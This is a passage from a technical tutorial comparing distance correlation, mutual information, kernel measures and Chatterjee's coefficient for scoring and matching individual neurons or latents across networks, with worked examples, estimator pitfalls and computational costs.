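Averaging over batches doesn't remove the inflation in the plain estimator's scores. *On the Versatile Uses of Partial Distance Correlation in Deep Learning* (Zhen, Meng and colleagues) compares layers of image networks during training, and averages the score over small batches because the full calculation would take too much computation. If you did this for single units, using the plain estimator and batches of 128, two independent normal units would score about 0.16 however many batches you used. The U-centred estimator avoids this problem.

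### Squared and unsquared values

Some papers and programs report the squared distance correlation but call it distance correlation, so a value of 0.5 in one paper can be equivalent to 0.25 in another.

The two forms can also appear in the same paper. Zhen and colleagues define distance correlation with the square root but leave it out of their training objective. In *NoPeek* (Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, 2020), a method for making a network's activations reveal less about its input, the published code returns the root, while the derivation of the gradient uses the square. The choice hardly matters when minimising the score of a single pair, since both forms are lowest at the same point, but it matters a good deal when comparing the score with a threshold.

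The five-point parabola is a convenient test of an unfamiliar program. A result of 0.52 means that the program computes the plain distance correlation, 0.27 its square, and −0.41 the corrected squared value. A result of −0.15 suggests that it mixes the two kinds of centring. *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* (Huo and Székely, 2014) gives the ordinary double-centring formula with the diagonal set to zero. This looks like a slip, because the rows then no longer sum to zero, but it doesn't affect the paper's algorithm, which uses the U-centred formula.

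### The permutation test

A permutation test estimates how high the score would be if the two units were unrelated. It keeps the first unit's activations in order, shuffles the second unit's, and computes the score again. Shuffling preserves each unit's distribution but breaks any link between the two units. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of scores, counting the original one, that are at least as high as the original.

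The parabola has only five inputs, so we can try every arrangement. The values 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 can appear in 30 distinct orders, and 23 of these score at least as high as the parabola, which makes the p-value 0.77. The average squared distance correlation over all 30 orders is 0.42, well above the parabola's 0.27. Even the highest-scoring orders (0, 1, 1, 4, 4 and its mirror image) would have a p-value of 0.067, so no arrangement of these values could pass a test at the usual 5% level.

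With 20 inputs at each value, shuffling gives an average squared value of only 0.017, so 0.27 stands out clearly.

Székely and colleagues measured the method's false-alarm rate on 10,000 independent samples for each of several sample sizes and distributions, using between 250 and 400 shuffles per test. At a nominal rate of 10%, the actual rate stayed between 9.6% and 10.7%, even for heavy-tailed data. On the most heavy-tailed data, a classical test that assumes normality gave false alarms up to 31% of the time.

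Some tests don't require shuffling. Székely and colleagues multiply $\mathcal V_n^2(x,y)$ by $n$ and divide by the product of the two units' mean distances. For independent units, this statistic averages about 1 in large samples, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The five-point parabola gives 0.80, and the 100-input version gives 15.9. Because the cutoff holds for any distribution with a finite mean, the test can be very conservative and miss real dependence.

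A newer shortcut multiplies the corrected squared distance correlation by $n$, adds 1, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution. Kontemeniotis, Vargiakakis and Tsagris (2025), in *On independence testing using the (partial) distance correlation*, compared it with the permutation test on 15 pairs of independent distributions. The permutation test's false-alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%, but the test was nearly 70 times slower than the shortcut on 50,000 observations. The shortcut was too conservative for two of the pairs, both of which included a mixture of skewed, heavy-tailed distributions. This conservatism may matter for matching, because neurons with a close counterpart have skewed, heavy-tailed inputs.

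As with Pearson correlation, shuffling tokens one by one makes the chance scores too low, so moving whole contexts as blocks is safer. The test can rule out a match on a small sample, but almost any pair of units will pass on a very large one, so passing there doesn't show whether the two units are close counterparts or only faintly dependent.

### The cost of one pair

Computing the score directly from its definition requires every pairwise distance, so time and memory grow with $n^2$. For 10,000 inputs, each unit's distance table has 100 million entries and takes up 800 megabytes at eight bytes per entry.

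For single units, Huo and Székely found an exact method whose time grows with $n\log n$ and whose memory grows only with $n$. Chaudhuri and Hu (2018), in *A fast algorithm for computing distance correlation*, simplified it to little more than two sorts. Both start by rewriting the score so that it needs only each input's total distance to all the others, plus one sum over pairs:

$$D = \sum_{k,l}|x_k-x_l|\,|y_k-y_l|$$

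The totals are easy once the activations are in order. If $x_1 \le \dots \le x_n$, and $s_i$ is the sum of the first $i$ values, then the total distance from input $i$ to the rest is

$$(2i-n)x_i + s_n - 2s_i$$

In the five-point example, this gives $(2-5)(-2) + 0 + 4 = 10$ for the first input, which matches the sum 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4.

The sum $D$ is harder to compute because of the absolute values. For any two inputs, $|x_k-x_l||y_k-y_l|$ equals $(x_k-x_l)(y_k-y_l)$ if both units put the inputs in the same order, and minus that product if they don't. These two cases are the concordant and discordant pairs of Kendall's correlation, and Huo and Székely adapted a fast algorithm for computing that correlation. Once the inputs are sorted by $x$, computing $D$ requires, for each input, the number of earlier inputs with a smaller $y$ and the sums of $x$, $y$ and $xy$ over those earlier inputs.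 Chaudhuri and Hu collect these four totals while sorting the inputs by $y$.

They timed the three approaches on a desktop computer. The table gives seconds for one pair, with their faster variant in the last column.

| Inputs | Direct computation | Huo and Székely | Chaudhuri and Hu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 16,384 | 9.5 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 1,048,576 | out of memory | 45 | 4.0 |
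| 4,194,304 | out of memory | 219 | 20 |

A permutation test repeats the calculation for each shuffle, which multiplies these times by the number of shuffles. For 16,384 inputs and 1,000 shuffles, Chaudhuri and Hu report 158 minutes for the direct method and under one minute for theirs.

Chaudhuri and Hu say their algorithm also allows tied values, whereas the earlier algorithm implicitly assumes that no two values are equal. This is necessary for ReLU units and sparse autoencoder latents, which are exactly zero on many inputs.

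Even the fast method needs all of a unit's activations at once because it sorts them, whereas Pearson correlation needs only running totals. If the timings keep growing at the same rate, scoring one pair of neurons over 100 million tokens would take about ten minutes on the same computer, provided the activations fit in memory. Using a sample is more practical, since the inflation is already small with 10,000 independent inputs.

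Chaudhuri and Hu note that the $n^2$ problem affects not only distance correlation but also HSIC, a kernel measure that is mathematically equivalent to distance covariance for a suitable choice of kernel.

### No sign

Distance correlation is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish a positive relationship from a negative one. A unit with activations −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 has a distance correlation of 1 with a copy of itself, and also with a unit whose activations are 2, 1, 0, −1, −2. A search for the best-scoring partner can therefore pair a unit with its opposite. That suits tanh units, because negating a tanh unit's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, but GELU neurons don't have this symmetry.

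The simplest way to find the sign of the relation is to compute the Pearson or Spearman correlation for the same pair. If both are close to 0 while the distance correlation is high, the relation probably rises in some places and falls in others, so it has no single sign.

### Perfect curves score below 1

Székely and colleagues prove that the sample distance correlation of two single units is 1 only if one unit's activations are a linear function of the other's. A score of 1 requires one centred distance table to be a multiple of the other. The distances themselves must then be proportional, so the activations lie on a straight line when plotted against each other.

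Distance correlation is below 1 for a curved relation, even when one unit determines the other exactly. If one unit takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and the other takes their cubes, the distance correlation is 0.93 and the Pearson correlation is 0.94. If the first unit takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the second takes 10 to the power of each, the distance correlation is 0.79 and the Pearson correlation is 0.76. Spearman correlation is 1 in both cases. These figures describe how the formulas treat the two curves and are not estimates from a random sample. When two units are related by a monotone curve, distance correlation offers little over Pearson, and Spearman does better than either.

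You could replace the activations with their ranks before computing the distances. Any strictly increasing relation without ties would then score 1, but you would lose the sizes of the activations, as you do with Spearman correlation.

The low scores of strongly curved relations can also affect which partner a unit is matched with. A perfect parabola has a distance correlation of 0.49 when the activations are spread evenly around zero, which is lower than the score of two normally distributed units with a Pearson correlation of 0.6. If unit 17 in network A had both kinds of partner in network B, a search by distance correlation would choose the noisy linear one. This may well be the right choice for someone looking for the same unit, but it means that distance correlation does not rank partners by how well one unit predicts another.

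### Thresholds do not carry over

Suppose an earlier study counted two neurons as a match if their Pearson correlation was above 0.5. The same threshold would be stricter for distance correlation, at least when the two units are jointly normal. For that case, Székely and colleagues derived an exact formula in terms of the Pearson correlation $\rho$. It is easiest to write with a helper function $g$:

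$$g(u) = u\arcsin u + \sqrt{1-u^2}, \qquad \mathcal R^2 = \frac{1 + g(\rho) - 2\,g(\rho/2)}{1 + g(1) - 2\,g(1/2)}$$

The formula gives these values:

| Pearson correlation | Distance correlation | Squared value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The distance correlation is at least 89% of the absolute Pearson correlation and always below it, except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. If a program returns the squared distance correlation, the gap is much larger, and a threshold of 0.5 on its output corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.75.

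Real activations are seldom normal, and the conversion depends on their distribution. In the power-of-ten example, the distance correlation was higher than the Pearson correlation. If each unit takes only two values, such as active and inactive, the distance correlation equals the absolute value of the Pearson correlation. It therefore adds nothing to the Pearson correlation if you reduce sparse autoencoder latents to whether or not they fire. Two latents that each fire on 10% of inputs, but never together, have a Pearson correlation of −0.11 and a distance correlation of 0.11. A pair that fires together slightly more often than chance can have the same distance correlation.

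## Scoring a pair of units with mutual information or kernel measures

A unit's distance correlation with its own cube is below 1, although each determines the other exactly. Mutual information avoids this because it depends on how well one unit's activation predicts the other's, whatever the shape of the relation. Li and colleagues used it alongside correlation in their early matching experiments. If the activations take separate values, the formula is

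$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the share of inputs on which one unit outputs $x$ and the other outputs $y$, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the shares for each unit alone. For independent units, $p(x,y)$ equals $p(x)p(y)$, so every logarithm is 0. The result is in bits, or in nats if the logarithms are natural, and one nat is 1.44 bits. For continuous activations, densities and integrals replace the shares and the sum.

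Mutual information also equals $H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$. Here $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$ is the entropy of a unit, which measures how uncertain its value is, and $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the two units' values taken together.

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger note in *Estimating Mutual Information* that stretching or bending either variable doesn't change the mutual information, provided the transformation is continuous and reversible. For jointly normal units with Pearson correlation $r$, the mutual information is $-\tfrac12\log_2(1-r^2)$, which gives 0.21 bits at a correlation of 0.5, 1.20 bits at 0.9 and 2.83 bits at 0.99.

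### Infinite and constant values

The formula gives infinity at a correlation of 1. Mutual information is also infinite whenever one continuous unit is an exact, smoothly varying function of another, because a real number known to unlimited precision carries unlimited information. Exact mutual information therefore can't rank a perfect copy above a perfect parabola, since both score infinity.

On a finite dataset, mutual information can also fail to distinguish a real relationship from a shuffled one. In the five-point parabola, the second unit's activations are the squares of the first's. Their mutual information over these five inputs is 1.52 bits, the full entropy of the squared unit. Every shuffled order of the squares also scores 1.52 bits, because the first unit never repeats a value, so its activation identifies the input and therefore the second unit's activation.

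Real networks come close to this situation. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) explains that with infinite precision and invertible activation functions, two different inputs almost surely produce different activations. Over 10,000 photographs, any two such units would have 13.3 bits of mutual information, the base-2 logarithm of 10,000, even if they were otherwise unrelated.

Researchers had the same difficulty when they tried to measure how much information a layer keeps about its input. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that in a deterministic network with tanh or similar units, this information is either infinite or a constant that doesn't depend on the weights. Earlier studies had reported changing values because they divided the activations into bins.

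### Binning

Binning means dividing each unit's range into intervals, counting how many inputs fall into each combination of intervals, and putting the resulting proportions into the formula. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), for example, used 30 equal intervals between −1 and 1.

Wide bins discard information. Two jointly normal units with a correlation of 0.5 have a mutual information of 0.21 bits. If you split each unit's activations at their mean, the two units fall on the same side for two-thirds of the inputs, and the binned score is only 0.08 bits. Narrow bins keep more detail but leave few inputs in each cell, so chance clumps look like dependence. The table gives the average score, in bits, of two independent units when every bin holds the same number of inputs.

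| Bins per unit | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.81 |

With 30 bins and 1,000 inputs, the estimated mutual information between two unrelated units is more than three times the true value for a pair with a correlation of 0.5. A binned score therefore needs a shuffled baseline with the same bins and inputs.

The placement of the bins also affects the score. ReLU activations have no upper limit, and *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that if the largest activation in the network sets the range, the bins for one layer depend on the activations in another. One huge activation can then put nearly all the other values in the lowest bin and bring the score close to zero. Choosing bins to hold equal counts avoids this, but a latent that is zero on 90% of inputs will still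 have 90% of them in one bin.

### Nearest neighbours

Kraskov and colleagues replaced fixed bins with a neighbourhood that adapts to the data. Plot each input as a point, with one unit's activation on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. Around point $i$, grow a square until it reaches the $k$-th nearest point. Then count the points that lie within the square's width at any height ($n_x$), and those that lie within its height at any horizontal position ($n_y$). If the units are closely related, inputs that are near point $i$ on one axis are usually near it on the other too, so both counts stay small. The estimate, in nats, is

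$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \psi(n) - \big\langle \psi(n_x+1)+\psi(n_y+1)\big\rangle$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs, the angle brackets average over all points, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm.

In all their simulations with independent variables, this estimate averaged zero within statistical error, but they had no proof that it always would. They recommend a $k$ of 2 to 4. A larger $k$ reduces random error but blurs fine structure, as wider bins do.

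The method assumes that no two points share a coordinate, so repeated exact zeros break it. Kraskov and colleagues add noise of about $10^{-10}$ to separate tied values, and *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019) extends the estimator to data that mix repeated and continuous values. Strong skew can also cause problems. The method failed on raw values from one very skewed distribution but worked well on their logarithms. Taking logarithms leaves the true mutual information unchanged.

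The estimate still does not converge for a perfect copy. With $k=3$, a unit compared with itself scores 8.6 bits on 1,000 inputs and 12.0 bits on 10,000, and the score rises by one bit each time the dataset doubles. Very strong relations are hard to estimate for a related reason. The method assumes that points are spread evenly inside each square, but in these relations they lie along a thin strip.

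Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026) use a faster method, the Gaussian-copula estimate, in *INTENSE*, a tool that screens the neurons of mice against behaviour such as speed and position. The estimate replaces each variable's values with normally distributed ones in the same order, then applies the mutual information formula for normal variables. In simulations, the tool found more of the true associations than screening by correlation did. For two single units, however, this estimate is a rank correlation on a different scale, and it gives the parabola a score of 0. The tool's minimum of 0.04 bits corresponds to a correlation of only 0.23. Its baseline is more useful for matching. It shifts one recording in time relative to the other instead of shuffling it, so each signal stays as smooth over time as it was.

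### Units with different entropies

The mutual information between two units can't exceed the smaller of their entropies. If we record only whether each unit fires, a latent that fires on 1% of inputs has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so it shares only 0.08 bits with a perfect copy. Two units that are each active on half the inputs, and agree on just two-thirds of them, also share 0.08 bits.

This matters mainly when you apply one threshold to every unit or want to know which of two matches is closer. It has little effect on the search for a single unit's best partner, because a perfect copy reaches the maximum score, whatever its value.

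Normalising mutual information puts the scores of different pairs on a common scale. Dividing by the smaller of the two entropies gives 1 whenever one unit determines the other, so the five-point parabola scores 1. Dividing by the joint entropy gives 1 only if each unit determines the other. The parabola then scores 0.66, because the sign of a number can't be recovered from its square. This stricter version seems better suited to finding the same unit in two networks.

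Neither version removes the inflation from small samples. Two independent units, each with 30 bins, still score about 0.15 on 1,000 inputs after division by their entropy of 4.9 bits. Both versions also require binned values, because the entropy of a continuous variable changes with its scale and can be negative. For nearest-neighbour estimates, inverting the formula for normal units gives the alternative score $\sqrt{1-2^{-2I}}$, with $I$ in bits. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the absolute Pearson correlation when the units are jointly normal.

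The maximal information coefficient can equal 1 even when the relation between two units is noisy. It is the highest normalised mutual information found over many grids, where each grid's mutual information is divided by the logarithm of the number of bins on the side with fewer bins. *A new coefficient of correlation* (Chatterjee, 2019) reports a score of 1.00 for 200 points in two clusters, with no relation inside either cluster. Two units that switch on together for half the inputs, but whose activations are otherwise unrelated, would produce the same pattern.

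### Kernel measures

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are. The most common one is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is 1 for equal activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, follows the same steps as distance covariance, with similarities in place of distances. If $K$ and $L$ are the two units' $n\times n$ matrices of similarities between inputs, then

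$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and multiplying a kernel matrix by $H$ on both sides centres it. Some papers divide by $(n-1)^2$ instead. Dividing HSIC by $\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)}$ gives a normalised score between 0 and 1, and the same ratio computed on whole layers is called centred kernel alignment.

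Distance covariance is a special case. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012) proved this in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, using the kernel

$$k(x,x') = \tfrac12\big(|x|+|x'|-|x-x'|\big)$$

The terms $|x|$ and $|x'|$ each depend on only one input, so centring removes them and leaves $-\tfrac12$ times the centred distance. Multiplying two such matrices gives a factor of ¼, so the squared distance covariance is four times this HSIC. The factor cancels in the normalised score, which therefore equals the squared distance correlation. Both are 0.266 for the five-point parabola.

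### What the kernel width changes

As the Gaussian kernel gets wider, normalised HSIC approaches the squared Pearson correlation and fails to detect the parabola. As the kernel gets narrower, each activation becomes similar only to itself, and the score for any two units without tied values approaches 1. The five-point parabola scores 0 with a very wide kernel, 0.22 with widths set to the median distance between activations, and 0.69 with a very narrow kernel. The 0.69 is not evidence that the units are related, because shuffling the squares into any order gives the same score.

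The usual rule is to set the width to the median distance, but papers apply it differently. *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence* (2016) sets $2\sigma^2$ to the median squared distance, so $\sigma$ is the median distance divided by $\sqrt2$. The rule can fail for sparse units. If a latent is zero on 90% of inputs, 81% of pairs of inputs have a distance of zero, so the median is zero and the kernel is undefined. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) leaves zero distances out of the median. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), which scores pairs of ReLU-like features, sets $\sigma$ to the standard deviation of the positive activations.

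The median distance can be a poor choice of kernel width even when it is well defined. Sejdinovic and colleagues tested variables whose dependence was a fine ripple across a wide range. The median reflected the whole range, so the Gaussian kernel blurred the ripple, and distance covariance detected it more often. The Gaussian kernel did better on another benchmark, which rotated independent variables to make them dependent. Distance covariance with distances raised to the power 1/3 beat both methods on each benchmark, since smaller powers act like narrower kernels. Sejdinovic and colleagues call ordinary distances a reasonable default, but not the most sensitive choice on either benchmark.

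### Chatterjee's rank coefficient

Chatterjee's coefficient measures how nearly one unit's activation is a function of the other's, and it needs no bins or kernels. Sort the inputs by the activation of unit $X$. Write down the ranks $r_1,\dots,r_n$ of unit $Y$'s activations in that order, and add up the jumps between neighbours to get $S = |r_2-r_1| + |r_3-r_2| + \dots + |r_n-r_{n-1}|$. Without ties, the score is

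$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3S}{n^2-1}$$

If the units are unrelated, the average jump is about $n/3$ and the score is near 0. If $Y$ is a function of $X$, inputs that are neighbours in $X$ usually have similar ranks in $Y$, so the jumps are small and the score approaches 1 as the sample grows. Chatterjee proved that the population value is 0 only under independence and 1 only when $Y$ is a function of $X$.

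Without ties, the highest possible score for $n$ inputs is $(n-2)/(n+1)$, which is well below 1 for small samples (0.86 for 20 inputs). Chatterjee uses a different denominator when values in $Y$ are tied, and he breaks ties in $X$ at random. With his version for ties, the parabola scores 0 on five inputs but 0.95 on 100 inputs, 20 at each of the five values.

The coefficient is deliberately asymmetric. A unit predicts its own square perfectly, but the square predicts the unit with a population score of 0.25. In Francis Galton's 1875 measurements of sweet peas, mother plants predict daughters with a score of 0.11, while daughters predict mothers with a score of 0.92. Each recorded daughter diameter occurs with only one mother diameter, probably because of how the data were recorded. A matching method can use the larger of the two scores, which is high if either unit determines the other, or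 the smaller, which is high only if each determines the other.

Chatterjee's coefficient has low sensitivity to weak, smooth relations. In his simulations with 100 points, it beat distance correlation and HSIC on oscillating relations but did worse on linear and circular ones. For two jointly normal units with a Pearson correlation of 0.1, the expected score reaches the usual 5% cutoff only at about 35,000 inputs, compared with about 270 for Pearson. Shi, Drton and Han (2020) proved in *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* that the coefficient is less efficient than three older rank-based tests of independence. Chatterjee considers this a concern only in small samples, which is reasonable for detecting dependence. But the scores stay low at any sample size. For example, a Pearson correlation of 0.5 between normal units corresponds to a score of 0.14.

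Chatterjee's coefficient is very fast to compute. When he tested one pair on 10,000 points, it took 0.011 seconds, against 89 seconds for distance correlation and 861 seconds for HSIC. The other two tests each used 200 shuffles, which his coefficient did not need. He also used the slow $n^2$ method for distance correlation, so the gap would be much smaller with the faster algorithms.

### The measures side by side

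The costs are for one pair of units on $n$ inputs, without a permutation test.

| Measure | Range | Shows sign? | What a top score means | Choices to make | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | −1 to 1 | yes | activations lie on a straight line | none | $n$ |
| Spearman, Kendall | −1 to 1 | yes | both units order the inputs alike | treatment of ties | $n\log n$ |
| Distance correlation | 0 to 1 | no | activations lie on a straight line | plain or corrected, squared or not | $n\log n$ |
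| Mutual information, binned | 0 to the smaller entropy | no | one unit's bin determines the other's | bins, normalisation | $n$ |
| Mutual information, nearest neighbours | about 0 upwards, no fixed maximum | no | depends on sample size | $k$, treatment of ties | about $n$ with grids, $n^2$ without |
| Normalised HSIC, Gaussian kernel | 0 to 1 | no | a straight line, or too narrow a kernel | kernel width | $n^2$ |
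| Chatterjee | about 0 to 1 | no | one unit is a function of the other | direction | $n\log n$ |

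## Which relations each measure finds and which it misses

Two measures can give the same score for one pair of units but scores of 0.90 and 0.03 for another. Whether they agree depends mostly on how the activations are distributed and how the two units are related. The scores below are for made-up units. They come from the formulas, assuming an unlimited number of inputs, not from measurements of trained networks.

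### Units that are either on or off

Suppose we record only whether each unit fires, as 1 or 0. If unit $X$ fires on a share $p$ of the inputs, $Y$ fires on a share $q$, and both fire together on a share $p_{11}$, their Pearson correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{p_{11} - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

Statisticians call this the phi coefficient, and *smartcor* (2026) gives a proof that it equals the Pearson correlation whenever both variables vary.

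The rule that the distance correlation of two on/off units equals $|\phi|$ follows in a few steps. The distance between two on/off values is 0 or 1, and both of these numbers equal their own squares, so $|x-x'| = (x-x')^2$. Centring squared distances gives $-2(x-p)(x'-p)$. Now multiply the centred distances of the two units and average over independent pairs of inputs:

$$\mathcal V^2(X,Y) = E\big[4\,(X-p)(X'-p)(Y-q)(Y'-q)\big] = 4\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)^2$$

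The average splits into two equal factors because the two inputs are independent draws. For $X$ with itself, the same step gives $4\,\mathrm{Var}(X)^2$, so

$$\mathcal R^2 = \frac{4\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)^2}{\sqrt{4\,\mathrm{Var}(X)^2 \cdot 4\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)^2}} = \phi^2$$

*Distance Covariance, Independence, and Pairwise Differences* (Raymaekers and Rousseeuw, 2024) expresses the squared distance covariance of two units that are each either on or off as a sum over the four combinations of on and off. Each term is the squared difference between the combination's observed frequency and the frequency expected under independence. All four differences have the same size, $|\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)|$, so the sum equals four times the squared covariance.

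For example, if two units each fire on 1% of tokens and fire together on 0.5%, their covariance is 0.005 − 0.0001 = 0.0049 and each variance is 0.0099. The Pearson correlation and the distance correlation are then both 0.49.

For two on/off units, most of the other measures also reduce to phi or its square. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) notes that Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau-b equal phi in this case. *The Chi-Square Test of Distance Correlation* (2019) proves that if a unit takes $m$ distinct values, its centred distance table has at most $m-1$ non-zero eigenvalues. An on/off unit therefore has only one, so its table is a multiple of $(x-p)(x'-p)$. A centred kernel matrix has the same form, so normalised HSIC with a Gaussian kernel equals $\phi^2$ at every kernel width.

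Distance correlation also loses its main advantage when both variables are on/off. *A geometric view on Pearson's correlation coefficient and a generalization of it* (2018) points out that zero correlation between two such variables implies independence. So once you reduce latents to whether they fire, choosing between linear, rank, distance and kernel measures can't change which partner has the largest absolute score.

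Mutual information can still change which unit is chosen as the match. Suppose a unit in network A fires on 1% of tokens, and network B has two candidate matches. Candidate 1 also fires on 1% of tokens, and half of those tokens activate A's unit. Candidate 2 fires on 5% of tokens, including every token that activates A's unit.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson or distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.44 |
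| Mutual information (bits) | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| Mutual information divided by joint entropy | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Candidate 1 has the higher correlation with A's unit, but candidate 2, which might detect dogs where A's unit detects poodles, has the higher mutual information. Dividing mutual information by the joint entropy puts candidate 1 first again. Candidate 2's correlation of 0.44 is the highest possible given how often the two units fire. If one unit fires on a share $p$ of inputs and the other on a larger share $q$, phi (the correlation between two on/off variables) cannot exceed $\sqrt{p(1-q)/(q(1-p))}$. *Measuring Dependence between Events* concludes from this ceiling that phi is not particularly useful for on/off variables. That seems too harsh for matching, where a large difference in firing rates is evidence against a match. But a threshold of 0.5 would reject candidate 2 even though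 it fires whenever A's unit does.

The measures can give different results even when a unit has only three activation levels. Suppose a unit in network A outputs 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and a unit in network B fires only when the unit in A outputs 1. The Pearson and rank correlations between the two units are 0, but the distance correlation is 0.56.

### Rare activations over background noise

Many units respond strongly to a few inputs and fluctuate slightly on the rest. If two units both output 30 on the same 1% of tokens and independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 on all the others, their Pearson correlation is 0.90, their distance correlation is 0.67 and their Spearman correlation is 0.03. If the noise is replaced with exact zeros, all three scores are 1.

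Pearson correlation is high because the rare large values supply most of the variance. Spearman correlation is low because 99% of the ranks come from noise, and the jump from noise to 30 counts as a single step in rank, like any other. Distance correlation falls between them. In 98% of pairs of tokens, both tokens carry only noise, and the distances in one unit are unrelated to those in the other. The other 2% are mostly pairs of one active and one inactive token, with distances near 30 in both units.

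The scores depend on how large the activation is relative to the noise:

| Activation, in standard deviations of the noise | Pearson | Distance correlation | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

For a ReLU unit, the result depends on the background values before ReLU is applied. If they are negative, as they usually are for sparse autoencoder latents, ReLU turns them into exact zeros and every measure finds the match. If they are spread evenly around zero, half of them stay positive, and the Spearman correlation in the example rises only from 0.030 to 0.034.

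GELU squeezes negative inputs into the range from −0.17 to 0, where their standard deviation is at most 0.085. An activation of 3 is then at least 35 standard deviations above this background noise, so Pearson and distance correlation do well. But GELU doesn't produce the long run of ties that helps rank correlations. The tiny background values still have an order, and Spearman correlation gives that order as much weight as the large activations. The same problem arises for any unit recorded before its activation function. This matters in practice because the GPT-2 neurons with close counterparts tend to have skewed, heavy-tailed inputs of roughly this kind.

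*Myths about linear and monotonic associations* argues against ruling out Pearson correlation in advance when a relation is monotone but not linear, although textbooks usually recommend rank correlation for such relations. The noisy pair supports the paper's view, but its relation is unusual, with a perfect match on 1% of tokens and no relation on the rest.

Böttcher (2020), in *Notes on the interpretation of dependence measures*, objects to distance correlation because its value shifts systematically with the distributions of the two variables. For single continuous variables he recommends a "copula" version, in effect distance correlation computed on ranks, so that scores can be compared even when the units' distributions have different shapes. But on the noisy pair the rank version scores only 0.03, like Spearman, because ranking discards the size of the gap between 30 and the noise.

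The true mutual information of the pair is 0.08 bits with or without the noise, because a value of 30 in one unit shows that the other fired too. But an estimate can easily miss the relation. With ten bins of equal count, the active tokens share the top bin with nine times as many noise tokens, and the estimate drops to 0.005 bits, which is below the average for two unrelated units on 10,000 inputs.

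One remedy is to set a threshold, say at 5, and treat every activation above it as on. Both units then become on/off units that fire on the same tokens, and all the scores are 1. The sizes of the activations above the threshold need a separate comparison.

### Opposite halves of one quantity

A ReLU unit cannot output negative numbers, so a network may use two units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, to represent both signs of a quantity $z$. One might respond to edges that go from light to dark and the other to edges from dark to light. A search through network B for a match to network A's $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ unit might compare it with B's $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ unit.

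If $z$ has a normal distribution around zero, the scores are:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Pearson | −0.47 |
| Spearman | −0.86 |
| Kendall, tau-b | −0.67 |
| Distance correlation | 0.61 |

A search for the highest signed score drops the opposite unit, because its score is negative and any unit unrelated to $z$ would rank above it with a score of about 0. A search by distance correlation keeps it, with a score of 0.61. Two jointly normal units need a Pearson correlation of about 0.66 to reach that score, so the opposite unit could rank above a unit that responds in the same direction as $z$ but with some noise.

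The units $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ in network A and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ in network B can fairly be called related, because both depend on $z$ and subtracting the second from the first gives $z$ exactly. But whenever A's unit is active, B's is 0, so it doesn't determine A's exact value. The pair is good evidence that both networks compute $z$, but a count of matched units shouldn't include it because it is poor evidence that they share a unit. If B also has its own copy of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, that copy will score 1 and be chosen as the match instead.

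Neuroscientists face the same choice when they ask which neurons respond to which behaviour. Because mutual information has no sign, Pospelov and colleagues apply a separate filter for direction. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the filter compares the neuron's mean activity during the behaviour with its mean at other times. For a quantity such as speed, it compares activity above and below the median. They discard a neuron-behaviour pair if activity isn't higher on the expected side.

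The filter affects the results noticeably. In a comparison on mouse recordings, another method selected 72 neurons as related to speed that the team's tool, INTENSE, did not. Of these, 45 were less active when the mouse moved faster than its median speed. For matching units, one could compare the average activation of B's unit on inputs where A's unit is active with its average on inputs where A's unit is inactive. The opposite pair fails this check because B's unit averages 0 on the inputs where A's unit is active.

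### Relations that rise and then fall

Rank correlations can detect any curve that keeps rising, but *Same But Different* (2019) stresses that being limited to monotone relations is still a significant restriction. The parabola is the usual example of a relation they miss. Huo and Székely compared Pearson and distance correlation on nine example relations. In six of them, the Pearson correlation approached zero as the sample grew to 10,000 points, while the distance correlation stayed clearly above zero.

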